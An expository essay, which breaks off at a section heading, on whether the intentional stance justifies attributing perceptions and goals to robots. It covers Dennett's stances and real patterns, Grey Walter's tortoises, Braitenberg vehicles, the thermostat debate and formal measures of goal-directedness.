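# The intentional stance as a basis for attributing perception and goals to robots

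## The intentional stance and the inference from prediction to inner states

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. The observer assumes that it has beliefs about its surroundings and desires, then works out what an agent with those beliefs and desires ought to do next. The philosopher Daniel Dennett named the strategy, and *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) explained it with the example of a chess-playing computer. People use it on each other constantly, mostly without noticing, and they use it on robots too. Someone who watches a delivery robot swerve in a corridor will readily say that it saw the chair, updated its map and planned a detour.

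"Intentional" is used here as a technical term that refers to the "aboutness" that beliefs, hopes and fears have in common. For example, a belief that a chair blocks the way is about the chair. Intending to do something is only one case of aboutness, as Thellman and Ziemke (2019) point out in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*.

Descriptions like the one of the swerving robot often predict behavior well, but philosophers dispute how much one can infer from that success about what happens inside the machine. The answer depends partly on what a belief is and partly on how strong a conclusion one wants to draw.

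### Three ways to predict a detour

Suppose the robot carries parcels down an office corridor. A laser scanner near the floor measures the distance to nearby objects. A chair is in the way. The robot slows down a couple of metres before the chair, turns left, goes round it, and rejoins its course to the door at the far end.

An observer could have predicted this from the physical stance, using the laws of physics and the robot's physical makeup and circumstances, including the charge in the battery, the grip of the wheels, the light reflected from the chair legs and the current in every transistor. This method works for anything in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation in practice, so people reserve the physical stance for breakdowns, such as when a robot won't turn because a parcel strap is caught round its axle.

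Someone taking the design stance ignores the physics and predicts the robot's behavior from what its parts are for. The manual explains that the scanner's readings mark squares on a stored grid as occupied, that a planning program searches for the shortest route through the free squares, and that the motors follow that route. If every part works as designed, the robot will go left, where there is more room. Most people predict what an alarm clock will do in this way, without knowing whether it contains springs or silicon chips.

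Someone who takes the intentional stance can predict the robot's movement without even the manual. They assume that the robot knows there is a chair and wants to get to the door, and because the gap is on the left, they predict that it will go left.

Moving from the physical stance to the design stance, and then to the intentional stance, makes prediction easier but adds a way to be wrong at each step. A design-stance prediction fails if a part breaks. An intentional-stance prediction can also fail when every part works, because the design is not as good as the observer assumed. For example, if the robot's laser scans the corridor at ankle height, it detects the chair's four thin legs but not its seat. An observer who assumes the robot knows about the chair expects it to take a detour, but it may try to drive between the legs.

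Dennett thought the choice of stance was practical and that no one stance was the correct one. A person playing against a chess computer takes the intentional stance, the same person redesigning it takes the design stance, and a repairman takes the physical stance. He claimed that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design, so an opponent's best hope was to work out the best move and expect the computer to make it.

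### The recipe, and what it assumes about rationality

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, wrote the procedure out. Applied to the corridor it goes like this:

1. Decide to treat the robot as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Its scanner faces the chair, so it ought to believe that something blocks the middle of the corridor.
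3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same grounds. It is a delivery robot, so it ought to want to reach the door, and presumably to arrive without a collision.
4. Predict that it will act to further those goals in the light of those beliefs.

The observer works out what the robot ought to believe without looking inside it. Dennett's working rule is to attribute to a system all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience so far has made available. For the robot, these include the chair's position but not its colour. A false belief needs a special explanation, which will usually rest on true beliefs. For example, the robot wrongly takes the corridor to be blocked because a sheet of hanging plastic reflected the laser light early. The observer also starts by assuming that the robot is ideally rational, then revises that assumption downward as the robot's performance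 requires.

Dennett uses the term "intentional system" for anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity. He includes people, most other mammals, clams, chess computers and, in a modest way, thermostats.

Dennett noticed that when a prediction fails, people first change their minds about what the system knew or wanted, and question its rationality last. If a robot hits a chair it was predicted to avoid, an observer can say that it didn't see the chair, or that it saw the chair and had no objection to hitting it. Because an observer can explain away almost any single failure like this, a single case provides very little evidence. Stronger evidence comes from a long run of predictions that the observer commits to in advance.

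Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, argues that people can ascribe mental states to a robot without ascribing rationality to it, and vice versa. His example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose battery light comes on. Two observers both credit it with the belief that its battery is low, the belief that the docking station is in the kitchen, and the desire to recharge. One assumes that it will do whatever is most rational. The other assumes only that it regularly turns towards a room when it wants to recharge and believes the dock is there. Both expect it to head for the kitchen. But the second observer may also have learned that under certain conditions the robot makes a complete turn and stops, and can use this to predict its behaviour without asking whether the behaviour is sensible. Datteri suggests calling the second observer's attitude the "mentalistic design stance",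 which is not one of Dennett's original three stances.

One could also predict the detour without mentioning a belief, using what the psychologist John Anderson called rational analysis. The theorist specifies a goal, a model of the environment and some limits on computation, then derives the best behaviour under those conditions.

Datteri also objects that Dennett openly declines to define rationality. Without a list of the available actions and some way to score them, "the most rational thing to do" gives no precise prediction. This seems right, because whether the robot should go round the chair or wait for somebody to move it depends on how much a delay matters, which Dennett's method doesn't specify. Every prediction therefore jointly tests a belief, a desire, and an assumption about how the two lead to action. A correct prediction does not show which of the three made it correct.

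### Four conclusions of rising strength

Suppose the predictions keep coming true anyway. There are four things one might conclude, each of which claims more than the one before.

The most modest claim is that the description is useful. A person who thinks of the robot as wanting to get past will step to the right and avoid a bump. This claim is only about what people can do with the description, so it commits them to very little. A description can be useful even when it reveals nothing about inner life, as in Dennett's story of an electrician who worked out how to protect a water pump by assuming that lightning wants the best path to the ground and sometimes gets tricked into taking the second best.

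The next conclusion is that the behaviour has a real pattern, which exists whether or not anyone observes it. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed a test for when a description in terms of beliefs and desires is justified. His "unity condition" requires the description to group together episodes that have nothing simpler in common. If an animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water, one stimulus and one movement cover every case, so saying that it wants food adds nothing. Saying so does add something if the animal gets food in many ways, in response to many kinds of input, and the episodes are united only by being ways to get food. By this test, there are some grounds for attributing a goal to a robot that goes left round a chair, right round a bin and backwards out of a dead end, and ends up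 at the door each time, but none for a robot that turns left whenever something touches its bumper.

Bennett also allows for mistakes. From the creature's point of view, the situations need only resemble ones in which the behaviour would have worked, so a detour round a sheet of plastic still belongs with the others.

A much stronger conclusion is that the robot has inner states that match the description, meaning states that carry the information in question and affect what the robot does. Someone who says "It updated its map" is claiming this, but the detour alone does not establish it. A second robot with no map may take the same curve round the chair if it heads for a beacon at the door and veers towards whichever side of its scanner returns longer distances. To tell the two robots apart, an engineer can look for a stored state that changes when the chair moves and persists when the chair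 is out of view, and can then alter that state. If the engineer wipes the occupied squares from the first robot's grid and blocks new readings, the robot should drive straight into the chair.

The definition requires both information and an effect on behaviour. In a camera obscura (a dark room with a pinhole in one wall), a full-colour image of the outside world falls on the opposite wall, but as Dennett (1994) remarks in *Get Real*, the room does not see anything. The information is present but does not affect the room's behaviour. The state's content must also match the perception being attributed. A state that registers "something solid at ankle height" is enough for a robot to detour around a chair, but it falls well short of registering "a chair".

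The last conclusion is that the robot has experience, that the chair looks some way to it. None of the earlier steps implies this. Dennett said that people can treat a chess computer as an intentional system whether or not it is conscious. Similarly, an engineer who found the map and showed that the robot's steering depends on it would not have shown whether the robot has experience.

Thellman and Ziemke draw a related set of distinctions for research on how people deal with robots. They separate four questions that they found other researchers running together:

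- Do robots have minds? (the reality question)
- Do people think that robots have minds? (the belief question)
- What kinds of mental states do people ascribe to robots? (the attribution question)
- Does it help people to predict a robot if they ascribe mental states to it? (the intentional stance question)

Answering one of these questions doesn't necessarily answer another. Viewers who watch Donald Duck chase two chipmunks over stolen popcorn explain the chase by his anger, but they don't think the drawing is angry. A questionnaire about a robot's "mind" can mislead for this reason. A person may describe the robot in thoroughly mental terms and, minutes later, say no when asked directly whether it has a mind. Only the question of whether the robot really has mental states bears on the two strongest conclusions above, and surveys of observers cannot settle it.

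The last of the four questions is about usefulness. In 2019 Thellman and Ziemke judged that people clearly take the intentional stance towards robots, but that its predictive value was "largely unassessed". They proposed borrowing the false-belief test from child psychology. In the corridor example, the robot would scan the chair and leave, someone would move the chair while the robot was away, and an onlooker would predict where the robot will swerve when it returns. If the onlooker's ideas about the robot's beliefs are accurate, the answer will be that it swerves round the place where the chair used to be, at least until the scanner picks up the change. The test needs a false belief because an onlooker could predict the effect of a true one just by looking at the chair.

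They also expect robots to be harder than people in this respect. One robot on a busy street may detect objects behind walls while another cannot see through glass, and a pedestrian has to keep track of what each one can detect.

### Two views of what a belief is

Whether we can infer inner states from prediction depends on what we take beliefs to be. Dennett contrasts two views. On the first, having a belief is like having a virus, a fact inside the person about which outsiders make more or less educated guesses. On the second, it is like having talent or style, which others judge by interpreting what the person does.

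Representational realism follows the first picture, in which beliefs and desires are inner states that carry content and cause behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most contemporary philosophers of mind largely accept this view. Jerry Fodor held the most literal version, in which thinking consists of operations on sentences in an inner "language of thought", much as a computer manipulates expressions in machine code. To believe that water is H2O is to have a stored sentence with that content that one can retrieve for inference and planning. Fred Dretske started from more basic internal systems, whose function is to track features of the world. Some marine bacteria, for example, contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's field and steer them down, away from oxygen-rich water that is toxic to them. Dretske held that the magnets represent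 a direction but do not amount to beliefs, which require a whole network of such systems, partly acquired through learning and ready to guide behaviour.

Interpretationism, the position of Dennett and Donald Davidson, takes the second view. It holds that to have certain beliefs and desires is to behave, across a wide range of circumstances, as a rational agent with them would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the appeal of this position with Rudolfo, an alien who comes to Earth and becomes a tax lawyer, football fan and Democratic Party activist. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even though nobody knows what is inside his head.

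For an interpretationist, enough successful prediction can by itself establish that a system has beliefs. Dennett was more guarded in 1971, when he said that his definition did not claim that intentional systems "really have" beliefs and desires. By 1981 he was arguing that any system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense. A realist treats the same predictions as evidence of belief, often good evidence, but thinks that examining the system's internal workings could overturn it. Realists often cite machines that behave as a believer would but have the wrong internal workings, such as a giant lookup table or a puppet with a hidden operator.

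Dennett responded with a challenge about Cog, a humanoid robot under construction at MIT in the 1990s. Rodney Brooks and Lynn Andrea Stein directed the project, which Dennett had joined. Suppose a philosopher warns the engineers that Cog lacks "intrinsic intentionality", the genuine aboutness that human thoughts supposedly have. The engineers will want to know whether this will make Cog blunder about, fail to learn or destroy itself. If Cog can find a thorn in its finger and pull it out promptly, it is hard to see what they should fix.

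This is a fair question for anyone who thinks the missing ingredient makes no difference to performance. It has less force against a realist who only wants to know whether there is a map. The robot with a map and the robot that veers away from short readings behave the same way in one corridor, but they will behave differently elsewhere. If the chair is round a corner, where the first robot scanned it earlier in the day, only that robot can choose another route before the chair comes into range. Interpretationists can accept this too, since they consider behaviour across many circumstances, and they would credit the first robot with more beliefs.

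The two camps are therefore closer in practice than their labels suggest. Bennett quotes Dennett as granting that any interesting intentional system must have a great deal of internal complexity, and that discovering a much too simple mechanism counts against an elaborate intentional account. Their only lasting disagreement is over two machines that would behave alike in every possible circumstance but differ inside. Dennett would attribute the same beliefs to both, while Fodor would want to know what was stored in each.

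Bennett cautions both camps that a creature can believe something without having a separate item inside it that is the belief. A robot's information about the chair might be spread over thousands of numbers that are also used for other things.

### Real patterns

Critics accused Dennett of instrumentalism, the view that talk of beliefs is useful for prediction but does not describe anything real. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) is his fullest answer, and it depends on a definition of when a pattern is real.

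Dennett starts with small printed frames of 900 black and white dots. A program prints five black bars in each frame, alternating ten black dots with ten white dots along every row, and then adds random noise, a little in some frames and a lot in others. Sending someone an exact copy of a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. A frame with only a little noise can be sent in fewer bits by stating the rule for the bars and then listing the exceptions. On Dennett's definition, a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anybody has come up with it.

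Standard information theory puts numbers on this. If noise flips a share *q* of the *n* dots at random, the best code for the exceptions needs on average about

*n* × H(*q*) bits, where H(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*).

With a quarter of the 900 dots flipped, listing the exceptions takes about 730 bits, and the rule takes a few more. This is a small saving over 900 bits, but it is enough to make the bars a real pattern. With half the dots flipped, H is 1 and the exceptions alone take the full 900 bits, so the pattern is gone, even though the same program printed the frame.

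Dennett then turns to the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that switch on and off by one rule. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next tick, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. In principle, one could build a chess-playing computer from some 10 trillion of these cells. An observer could predict its future perfectly by applying the rule to every cell through hundreds of thousands of ticks. Or the observer could recognise it as a chess player, think of a good move, and predict that it will make that move. The second method is riskier, since the program may play badly, but it takes only a few seconds. Predicting that a person will duck if somebody throws a brick at them saves effort in a similar way.

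When Dennett says that beliefs are real, he means that descriptions in terms of belief pick out a real pattern in behaviour. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which physicists have good reason to take seriously even though nobody can find one by cutting an object open. He contrasts such patterns with those astrologers see, which no one has ever got rich by betting on. He also holds that the pattern has causal effects. A "Free Lunch" sign draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what people come to believe on reading it predicts the crowd far better than the colour of the lettering does.

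Dennett therefore does not accept the instrumentalist label. He calls his position "mild realism", but finally declines to choose between instrumentalism and realism because he thinks the view is clearer than either word. Datteri still classes the theory as instrumentalist, a reading that has some support in Dennett's earlier remark about beliefs as "idealised fictions". *Really Real Patterns* (2022) calls the degree of realism unclear and proposes a stricter criterion, on which a physical system properly has a pattern only if a short program can compute the interpretation that reveals it. This would rule out interpretations so contrived that the pattern comes from the interpreter.

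Dennett accepts that two observers could attribute different beliefs and desires to the same individual, predict its behavior equally well over the years, and still disagree in some important case, with no deeper fact to show which attribution was right. Realists find this hard to accept. For example, one engineer might say that a delivery robot wants to protect its parcels, and another that it wants to keep its distance from obstacles. Both allow for some errors in their predictions, which only occasionally differ. A realist would reply that the engineers can also check what the robot's software computes.

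In *Real Patterns*, Dennett argues that a neat pattern in behaviour need not come from an equally neat process inside. Fodor had supposed that it must, with noise added on top, as when a program prints bars and then spoils them. Dennett's counterexample is a set of frames made in nearly the opposite way. A program scatters black dots thickly around five points and thinly in between, with no edges anywhere. It then repeatedly places a small window on the frame and changes everything inside to the majority colour. Bars with fairly crisp edges appear, although no instruction specifies an edge. Close inspection can distinguish the two sorts of frame, but Dennett thinks it is often reasonable to ignore the difference when making predictions. That is sound advice for a person sharing a corridor with the robot, but whether the robot has a map is a question about the process inside it, which even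 a thousand correctly predicted detours may not settle.

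## Light-seeking tortoises and insect robots: simple machines described as having goals

Some of the first robots that people described as hungry, curious and self-aware had no map and no program. William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, showed two, Elmer and Elsie, to the press in December 1949, and six more followed in 1951. He called them tortoises and gave them a mock species name, *Machina speculatrix*, because they explored. He wanted to find out whether rich connections between a few parts could produce complex behaviour, because he could not hope to build a machine with as many parts as a brain. The circuit diagram of the 1951 machines survives, so readers can compare Walter's descriptions of the tortoises with what their parts did.

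### Two valves and two motors

A tortoise had one front wheel, which both drove and steered, and two free-running wheels behind. A photocell was mounted on the steering column, so it always faced the way the front wheel pointed, and a hood let in light only from that direction. The shell hung on a rubber mount and closed a switch when something pushed it or a slope tipped it. The photocell and this switch were the only sensors. The tortoise also had two valves, the glass tubes that amplified signals before transistors. Each valve worked a relay, an electrical switch that sent current either to the driving motor or to the steering motor.

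Walter (1953) explained in *The Design of M. Speculatrix* how the tortoise's circuit makes it seek light. In the dark, the steering motor keeps turning the front wheel while the driving motor runs at half speed, so the tortoise travels in loops and the photocell sweeps the horizon. When moderate light reaches the photocell, the two valves amplify the signal enough to switch the second relay. Steering stops and the tortoise drives off at full speed. If the light is not dead ahead, the tortoise drifts off course until the photocell loses the light and scanning starts again. Each repetition leaves the tortoise pointing a little closer to the light.

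When a light is bright, one valve alone amplifies the signal enough to switch the first relay. This restarts the steering at half speed, and the tortoise veers away. When the shell closes its switch, the second valve's output feeds back into the first. The circuit then oscillates about once a second instead of amplifying, and the tortoise alternately pushes and turns until it is clear of the obstacle.

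A table in Boden's *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises* lists the tortoises' motor speeds for three levels of light and for a displaced shell. It also gives the terms that Walter and his institute used for each behaviour.

| Condition | Driving motor | Steering motor | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | half speed | full speed | exploration |
| Moderate light | full speed | off | goal-seeking |
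| Bright light | full speed | half speed | search for an optimum |
| Shell displaced | alternates between half and full | alternates between full and half | discernment |

"Discernment" meant that a tortoise touching an obstacle stopped responding to the light until it had dealt with the obstacle, of which it kept a brief "memory". Walter himself explained that the valves cannot amplify the photocell's signal while they are oscillating, and that the memory is one more oscillation after the shell swings back. He also noted that a tortoise sometimes pushed small obstacles against the wall, and he warned that this tidying, though it looked sensible, came from simple reflexes interacting.

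The behaviour is hard to interpret even with the diagram. Walter fixed candles to the tortoises and took long-exposure photographs of their tracks. One shows Elsie approaching a lamp and circling it, and the institute's caption describes this as a search for the best level of light. Holland, in *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003), points out that the track does not show whether the lamp ever became bright enough to repel her. She may have kept losing the light and scanning for it again. In that case, she failed to reach the brightest spot, and nothing in her circuit was holding her at a preferred distance.

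### Hunger and the mirror

A BBC newsreel of 1950 told viewers that Elsie ran home to her kennel to recharge when her batteries began to fail. To produce this behaviour, Walter lit the hutch with a 20-watt lamp bright enough to repel a freshly charged tortoise. As the battery ran down, the valves amplified less, until the lamp no longer switched the first relay. The tortoise then drove up to the lamp and into the hutch, where a charger held it until the battery was full. The lamp then repelled it again, and it left the hutch.

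"Hungry" is a reasonable name for part of this, because the battery's voltage carries information about how much charge is left and affects where the tortoise goes, which makes it an inner state in the sense that matters here. Describing the tortoise as "going home to feed" is a stronger claim, since it suggests a belief about where the power is. Nothing in the circuit distinguishes the hutch lamp from any other lamp of the same brightness, so a tortoise with a weak battery should drive just as readily up to a lamp with no charger behind it. An observer who credits it with that belief would expect it to favor the hutch lamp.

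The tortoises also performed less well than the story suggests. Holland found no record of the whole cycle ever working completely. In the newsreel, Elsie runs straight to the hutch, but Holland thinks the steering had almost certainly been disabled on purpose. Walter admitted that most of his tortoises, left to themselves, would run out of power on the way. The lamp eventually set the hutch on fire, and nobody fitted a charger to the new one.

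Walter's most famous claim concerned the tortoise's behaviour in front of a mirror. He had added a small headlamp to show what the steering was doing, and it went out when the photocell picked up enough light. At a mirror, the headlamp's reflection was enough to switch it off. The reflection then disappeared, so the headlamp came back on, and the cycle repeated. Walter reported that the tortoise flickered and jigged at its reflection "like a clumsy Narcissus". He wrote in 1950 that if an animal did this, a biologist would be justified in crediting it with a capacity for self-recognition, because the tortoise behaved this way whenever it faced its own reflection, and only then. In a later talk, which *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance* reproduces, he said that the behaviour had surprised him, although he ought to have predicted it.

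If the tortoise danced always and only in front of a mirror, an observer could use the dance to tell that there was a mirror in the room. But no part of the circuit registers that the light is flickering in step with the tortoise's own headlamp, and nothing the tortoise does later depends on that fact. It is also doubtful that the dance happens only in front of a mirror. An experimenter who switched a torch off whenever the headlamp went out should get the same dance without one.

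The evidence for the dance itself is also thin. In the photograph of Elsie at the mirror, the brightest light is the candle on her back, which stays lit when the photocell detects it. Holland thinks the track looks more like Elsie repeatedly approaching the reflected light and bumping into the glass. It does not match the irregular path in the drawing Walter published in 1950. Engineers in Bristol built two working replicas in 1996, and a visitor in 2009 heard that the team had been unable to reproduce the mirror behaviour satisfactorily. That report is second-hand, and Holland allows that there may well have been a dance, but no surviving photograph clearly shows one.

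### Why guessing a mechanism is harder than building one

Walter recognized that watching a creature does not fully reveal how it works, even if it has only two nerve cells, A and B. By watching, an observer can tell whether A is active, B is active, or both are active independently. But the observer has to operate on the system to find out whether A drives B, B drives A, or each drives the other.

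The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg made a similar point about machines in general in *Vehicles* (1984), a book of thought experiments about toy vehicles. It is easy to build a small machine and see what it does, but much harder to work out what is inside a machine by watching it, because many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Braitenberg called this the law of "uphill analysis and downhill invention", and added that people who try to infer the mechanism tend to overestimate how complicated it is.

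One of Braitenberg's vehicles has two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back. Each motor runs faster when its sensor receives more light. Suppose the wires cross, so that each sensor controls the opposite wheel. A lamp ahead and to the left gives a reading of 6 on the left sensor and 4 on the right. The right wheel therefore turns at speed 6 and the left wheel at speed 4, and the vehicle swings left, towards the lamp. It speeds up as it gets closer, and Braitenberg remarked that it looks aggressive. If the wires run straight back instead, the left wheel turns faster, the vehicle swings away from the lamp, and it looks like a coward.

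This vehicle contains no stored goal and no record of where the lamp is. It compares its two sides through the difference in speed between its wheels. Someone who saw only its path could easily suppose that it locates the lamp, plots a course and corrects its errors. Walter's appendix also mentions a design with two photocells. He thought it would make a better guided missile but a worse "animal", because it would need to be aimed in roughly the right direction and would not look around.

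Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who later led the Cog project, built real robots in a similar spirit at MIT. He hoped to match the competence of insects before attempting that of people. Each robot had several layers of control, and each layer connected sensors to motors without using a central model. In one robot, the lowest layer moved it away from nearby objects, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Higher layers could override parts of the lower ones. Boden finds an equivalent arrangement in Walter's unpublished notes, where some reflexes take priority over others.

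In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), Brooks claimed that only the observer attributes a central representation or central control to such a robot. He said its purpose lies in how its layers work together, and that no part of it stores a list of goals and picks one. He was in a good position to say how the robots worked because he had designed them. He later wrote in *What Is It Like to Be a Robot?* that engineers can trace a robot's sensor values through its wiring and code, which they can hardly do for an animal, but he warned that some AI techniques make the tracing harder.

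Despite Brooks's argument, "It's heading for the far end of the room" may still predict the robot's behavior well and pick out a real pattern in Dennett's sense. The argument undermines the inference from that pattern to a stored goal. It gives no reason to think that other robots lack stored goals, since a robot that did store its destination might take the same path.

### The thermostat dispute

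A thermostat is simpler than any of these robots, and it became a standard test case for ascribing beliefs to machines. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, used it in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand how the machine is organised, predict what it will do, or repair it.

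McCarthy ascribed three possible beliefs to a thermostat: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is all right. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even beliefs about its own beliefs. In a passage that Thellman and Ziemke quote, he conceded that thermostats are easy to study and understand without these beliefs. But he thought the ascription was legitimate, and that such a simple case made it clearer what ascribing beliefs involves. When a program is complicated and a person knows only part of the machine's state, talk of beliefs may be the only reasonably brief way to express that knowledge.

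The philosopher John Searle objected in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that a theory of mind has to separate things that have minds from things that don't. For Searle, the subject starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that denies this is false. He was asking whether a thermostat has beliefs as people do, which can be true or false and can be held firmly or anxiously. On this view, McCarthy's standards show when it is convenient to describe a machine as having beliefs, but not whether it has them in that sense.

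McCarthy (1989), in *Review of three books by Daniel Dennett*, complained that Searle made no claims about what computers can't do and only denied that what they do counts as having beliefs. McCarthy preferred to treat "about" as a term with a limited range of use, like an electronic component that works only within its maker's specifications. A robot's manufacturer would guarantee that, under stated conditions, treating certain of the robot's beliefs as being about certain things will not make the robot fail to achieve its goals. An engineer could use such a guarantee, but it would not satisfy Searle, because he was not asking about performance.

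Dennett's reply, in *True Believers*, first grants that a simple thermostat's states are not about rooms or heat in particular. The same control device, attached to a different sensor and a valve, could regulate the water in a tank, and "too cold" would become "too empty". Dennett then imagines giving the thermostat several ways to detect temperature, a camera that can pick out shivering people, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. With each addition, fewer interpretations fit all of its internal structure and behavior. Eventually only one is workable in practice, although others remain possible in principle. Dennett saw no particular point at which real belief begins.

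This explains well why it matters so little how anyone describes a thermostat. It also fits the tortoises, whose response to a lamp one could describe equally well as being about food, home or daylight. It does less to answer Searle, who could accept that a rich system's states have only one workable interpretation and still deny that they are beliefs. But an engineer who wants to know whether the system has states that carry particular information and guide its behaviour would look for Dennett's extra connections.

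People who study agency mathematically still disagree about whether thermostats are agents or only behave as if they were, according to *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024). The paper's own "as-if" approach lets its theory cover simple systems even if they turn out not to be agents.

### Formal tests of a goal attribution

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. A "device" hypothesis describes a system by a rule from inputs to outputs. An "agent" hypothesis describes it by a goal, and assumes that the system usually picks the best action for reaching that goal and sometimes slips. If both kinds start with equal odds, the probability that the system is an agent is

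P(agent | behaviour) = *M*_g / (*M*_g + *M*_d),

where *M*_g is the probability that the agent hypotheses, averaged together, give to the observed actions, and *M*_d is the same for the device hypotheses. The averages can give less weight to longer descriptions, for example 2^(−*ℓ*) for a description of *ℓ* bits. A goal therefore does well when it briefly describes behaviour that would otherwise need a long rule. The network that proposed moves in the Go program AlphaGo simply reacted to the board, but "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than a list of its internal weights. Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on a knife edge, since the two descriptions of it are about equally simple.

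One test of the method used a triangle that moved around a small grid containing four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. The possible devices reacted only to the kind of cell ahead and the last move, which still allowed about 10^14 different rules. The method classed some behaviours as better described by a goal and others as better described by a rule.

The result depends heavily on which devices the observer considers. For example, suppose an observer watches a light-seeking machine make ten turns, all towards a lamp. Each turn has a probability of 0.9 if the machine seeks light and 0.5 if it turns at random. The likelihood ratio is (0.9/0.5)^10, or about 357. With equal starting odds, the probability that the machine seeks light is about 99.7 per cent.

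If the device uses Braitenberg's crossed wires instead of a coin, it steers towards its brighter sensor with an occasional slip, and also gives each turn a probability of 0.9. The ratio then falls to 1 and the probability of a goal to 50 per cent. If the observer divides the device hypothesis evenly between the coin and the crossed wires, the ratio is about 2, but only because half the weight is on the coin. Ten more turns of the same sort would barely change this ratio. The figure of 357 is evidence against randomness, but not evidence about whether the machine stores a goal.

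Orseau and colleagues noticed a related problem. If the devices include every possible program, one of them can contain a general procedure for working out the best action, which lets it imitate any agent with a fixed increase in length. This limits the advantage the agent hypothesis can gain, however long anyone watches. They suggested penalising slow programs, which weakens the effect.

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object that Orseau's method considers only what a system actually does. They propose intervening to see how the system responds to changes, and define agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy (the rule by which they turn inputs into actions) if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is well suited to stopping the water, but it is not an agent by this definition because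 it would not change if the pipe were wider.

Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slides the other way otherwise. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. The experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse repeated trials in which to learn this. If the mouse switches to choosing left, its decisions depend on their consequences. Kenton and colleagues represent such experiments in a causal graph, with extra variables for the mouse's decision rule and for the way the world responds. An algorithm then uses the results to identify which variables are decisions and which are the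 goals they serve.

A thermostat fails this test by itself. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same of most policies learned by trial and error, which do not change once training stops. Walter's tortoises also fail by themselves, because it was Walter who could respond to consequences. He noted that inverting the photocell's connections reverses the effect of light, and a tortoise wired that way would keep avoiding lamps until somebody rewired it.

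MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, returned to prediction and asked how much a goal helps. They compare a system's policy with a set of model policies, one for each level of success at the goal, from the worst possible to the best. Each model policy is as random as it can be while still reaching its level. Their measure is

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ].

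Here U is the goal written as a utility function, π is the system's policy, and π′ ranges over the model policies. D is each decision, Pa_D is the information available when the system makes it, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The formula takes the score of the model policy that best predicts the decisions and subtracts the score of a random guess.

If a mouse with two options heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model policy does the same, and its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19, against a maximum of 0.69 for a mouse that always heads for the cheese. A machine that turns towards the light nine times in ten scores about 0.37 per turn, whether it computes the lamp's position or has two crossed wires.

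The measure has some sensible properties. Doubling all the utilities does not change a system's score, and a system scores zero for any outcome it cannot influence. A system that reliably avoids an outcome scores as highly as one that reliably brings it about, although a change of sign can distinguish the two. Scores are also lower when a goal is easier to achieve. MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a simulated grid with a cliff from one square to four, and the best policy scored lower each time. More ways of behaving would have succeeded, so success was weaker evidence of a goal.

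One of their theorems applies to Elsie's hutch. If a system's decisions affect a later outcome only through an intermediate variable, the system scores at least as highly for the intermediate variable as for the later outcome. So if a tortoise's movements affected its battery only by bringing it to the charger, it would score at least as highly for being in the hutch as for having a full battery, and one could not conclude from the score that it went there to feed.

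MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score depends on which variables the observer chooses, and that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing its own actions. The score also depends on the situations the system meets, so a policy can score well for a goal that merely coincided with the real one in training. They think that examining a network's internal workings might avoid both problems, and they plan to apply their measure to goals defined over a network's hidden states. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) builds on Orseau's approach but also examines a policy's internals, and it includes experiments in more complex environments than small grids.

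*The Veto Variable* (2026), a theoretical paper on how AI systems with goals would treat human override, cites such measures in answer to the worry that goals are only an observer's interpretation. It argues that the measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to a list of candidate goals. This is an improvement, since two observers can see exactly where they disagree. But the observer still supplies the list, and a high score for light-seeking does not show whether the machine has a stored goal or only two crossed wires.

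## Shakey: a robot with a written world model and plans

The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California developed Shakey, a wheeled robot, between 1966 and 1972. Shakey stored its goals and its information about its surroundings as written statements in a computer's memory, so anyone could check whether it had a stored goal by printing out the statements. SRI's web page *Shakey the Robot* calls it the first mobile robot able to "perceive and reason about its surroundings", and *Life* magazine called it the "first electronic person" in 1970. Nilsson (1984) reprinted large parts of the project's technical reports in *Shakey the Robot*, so readers can compare such descriptions with the program.

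### The robot and its list of statements

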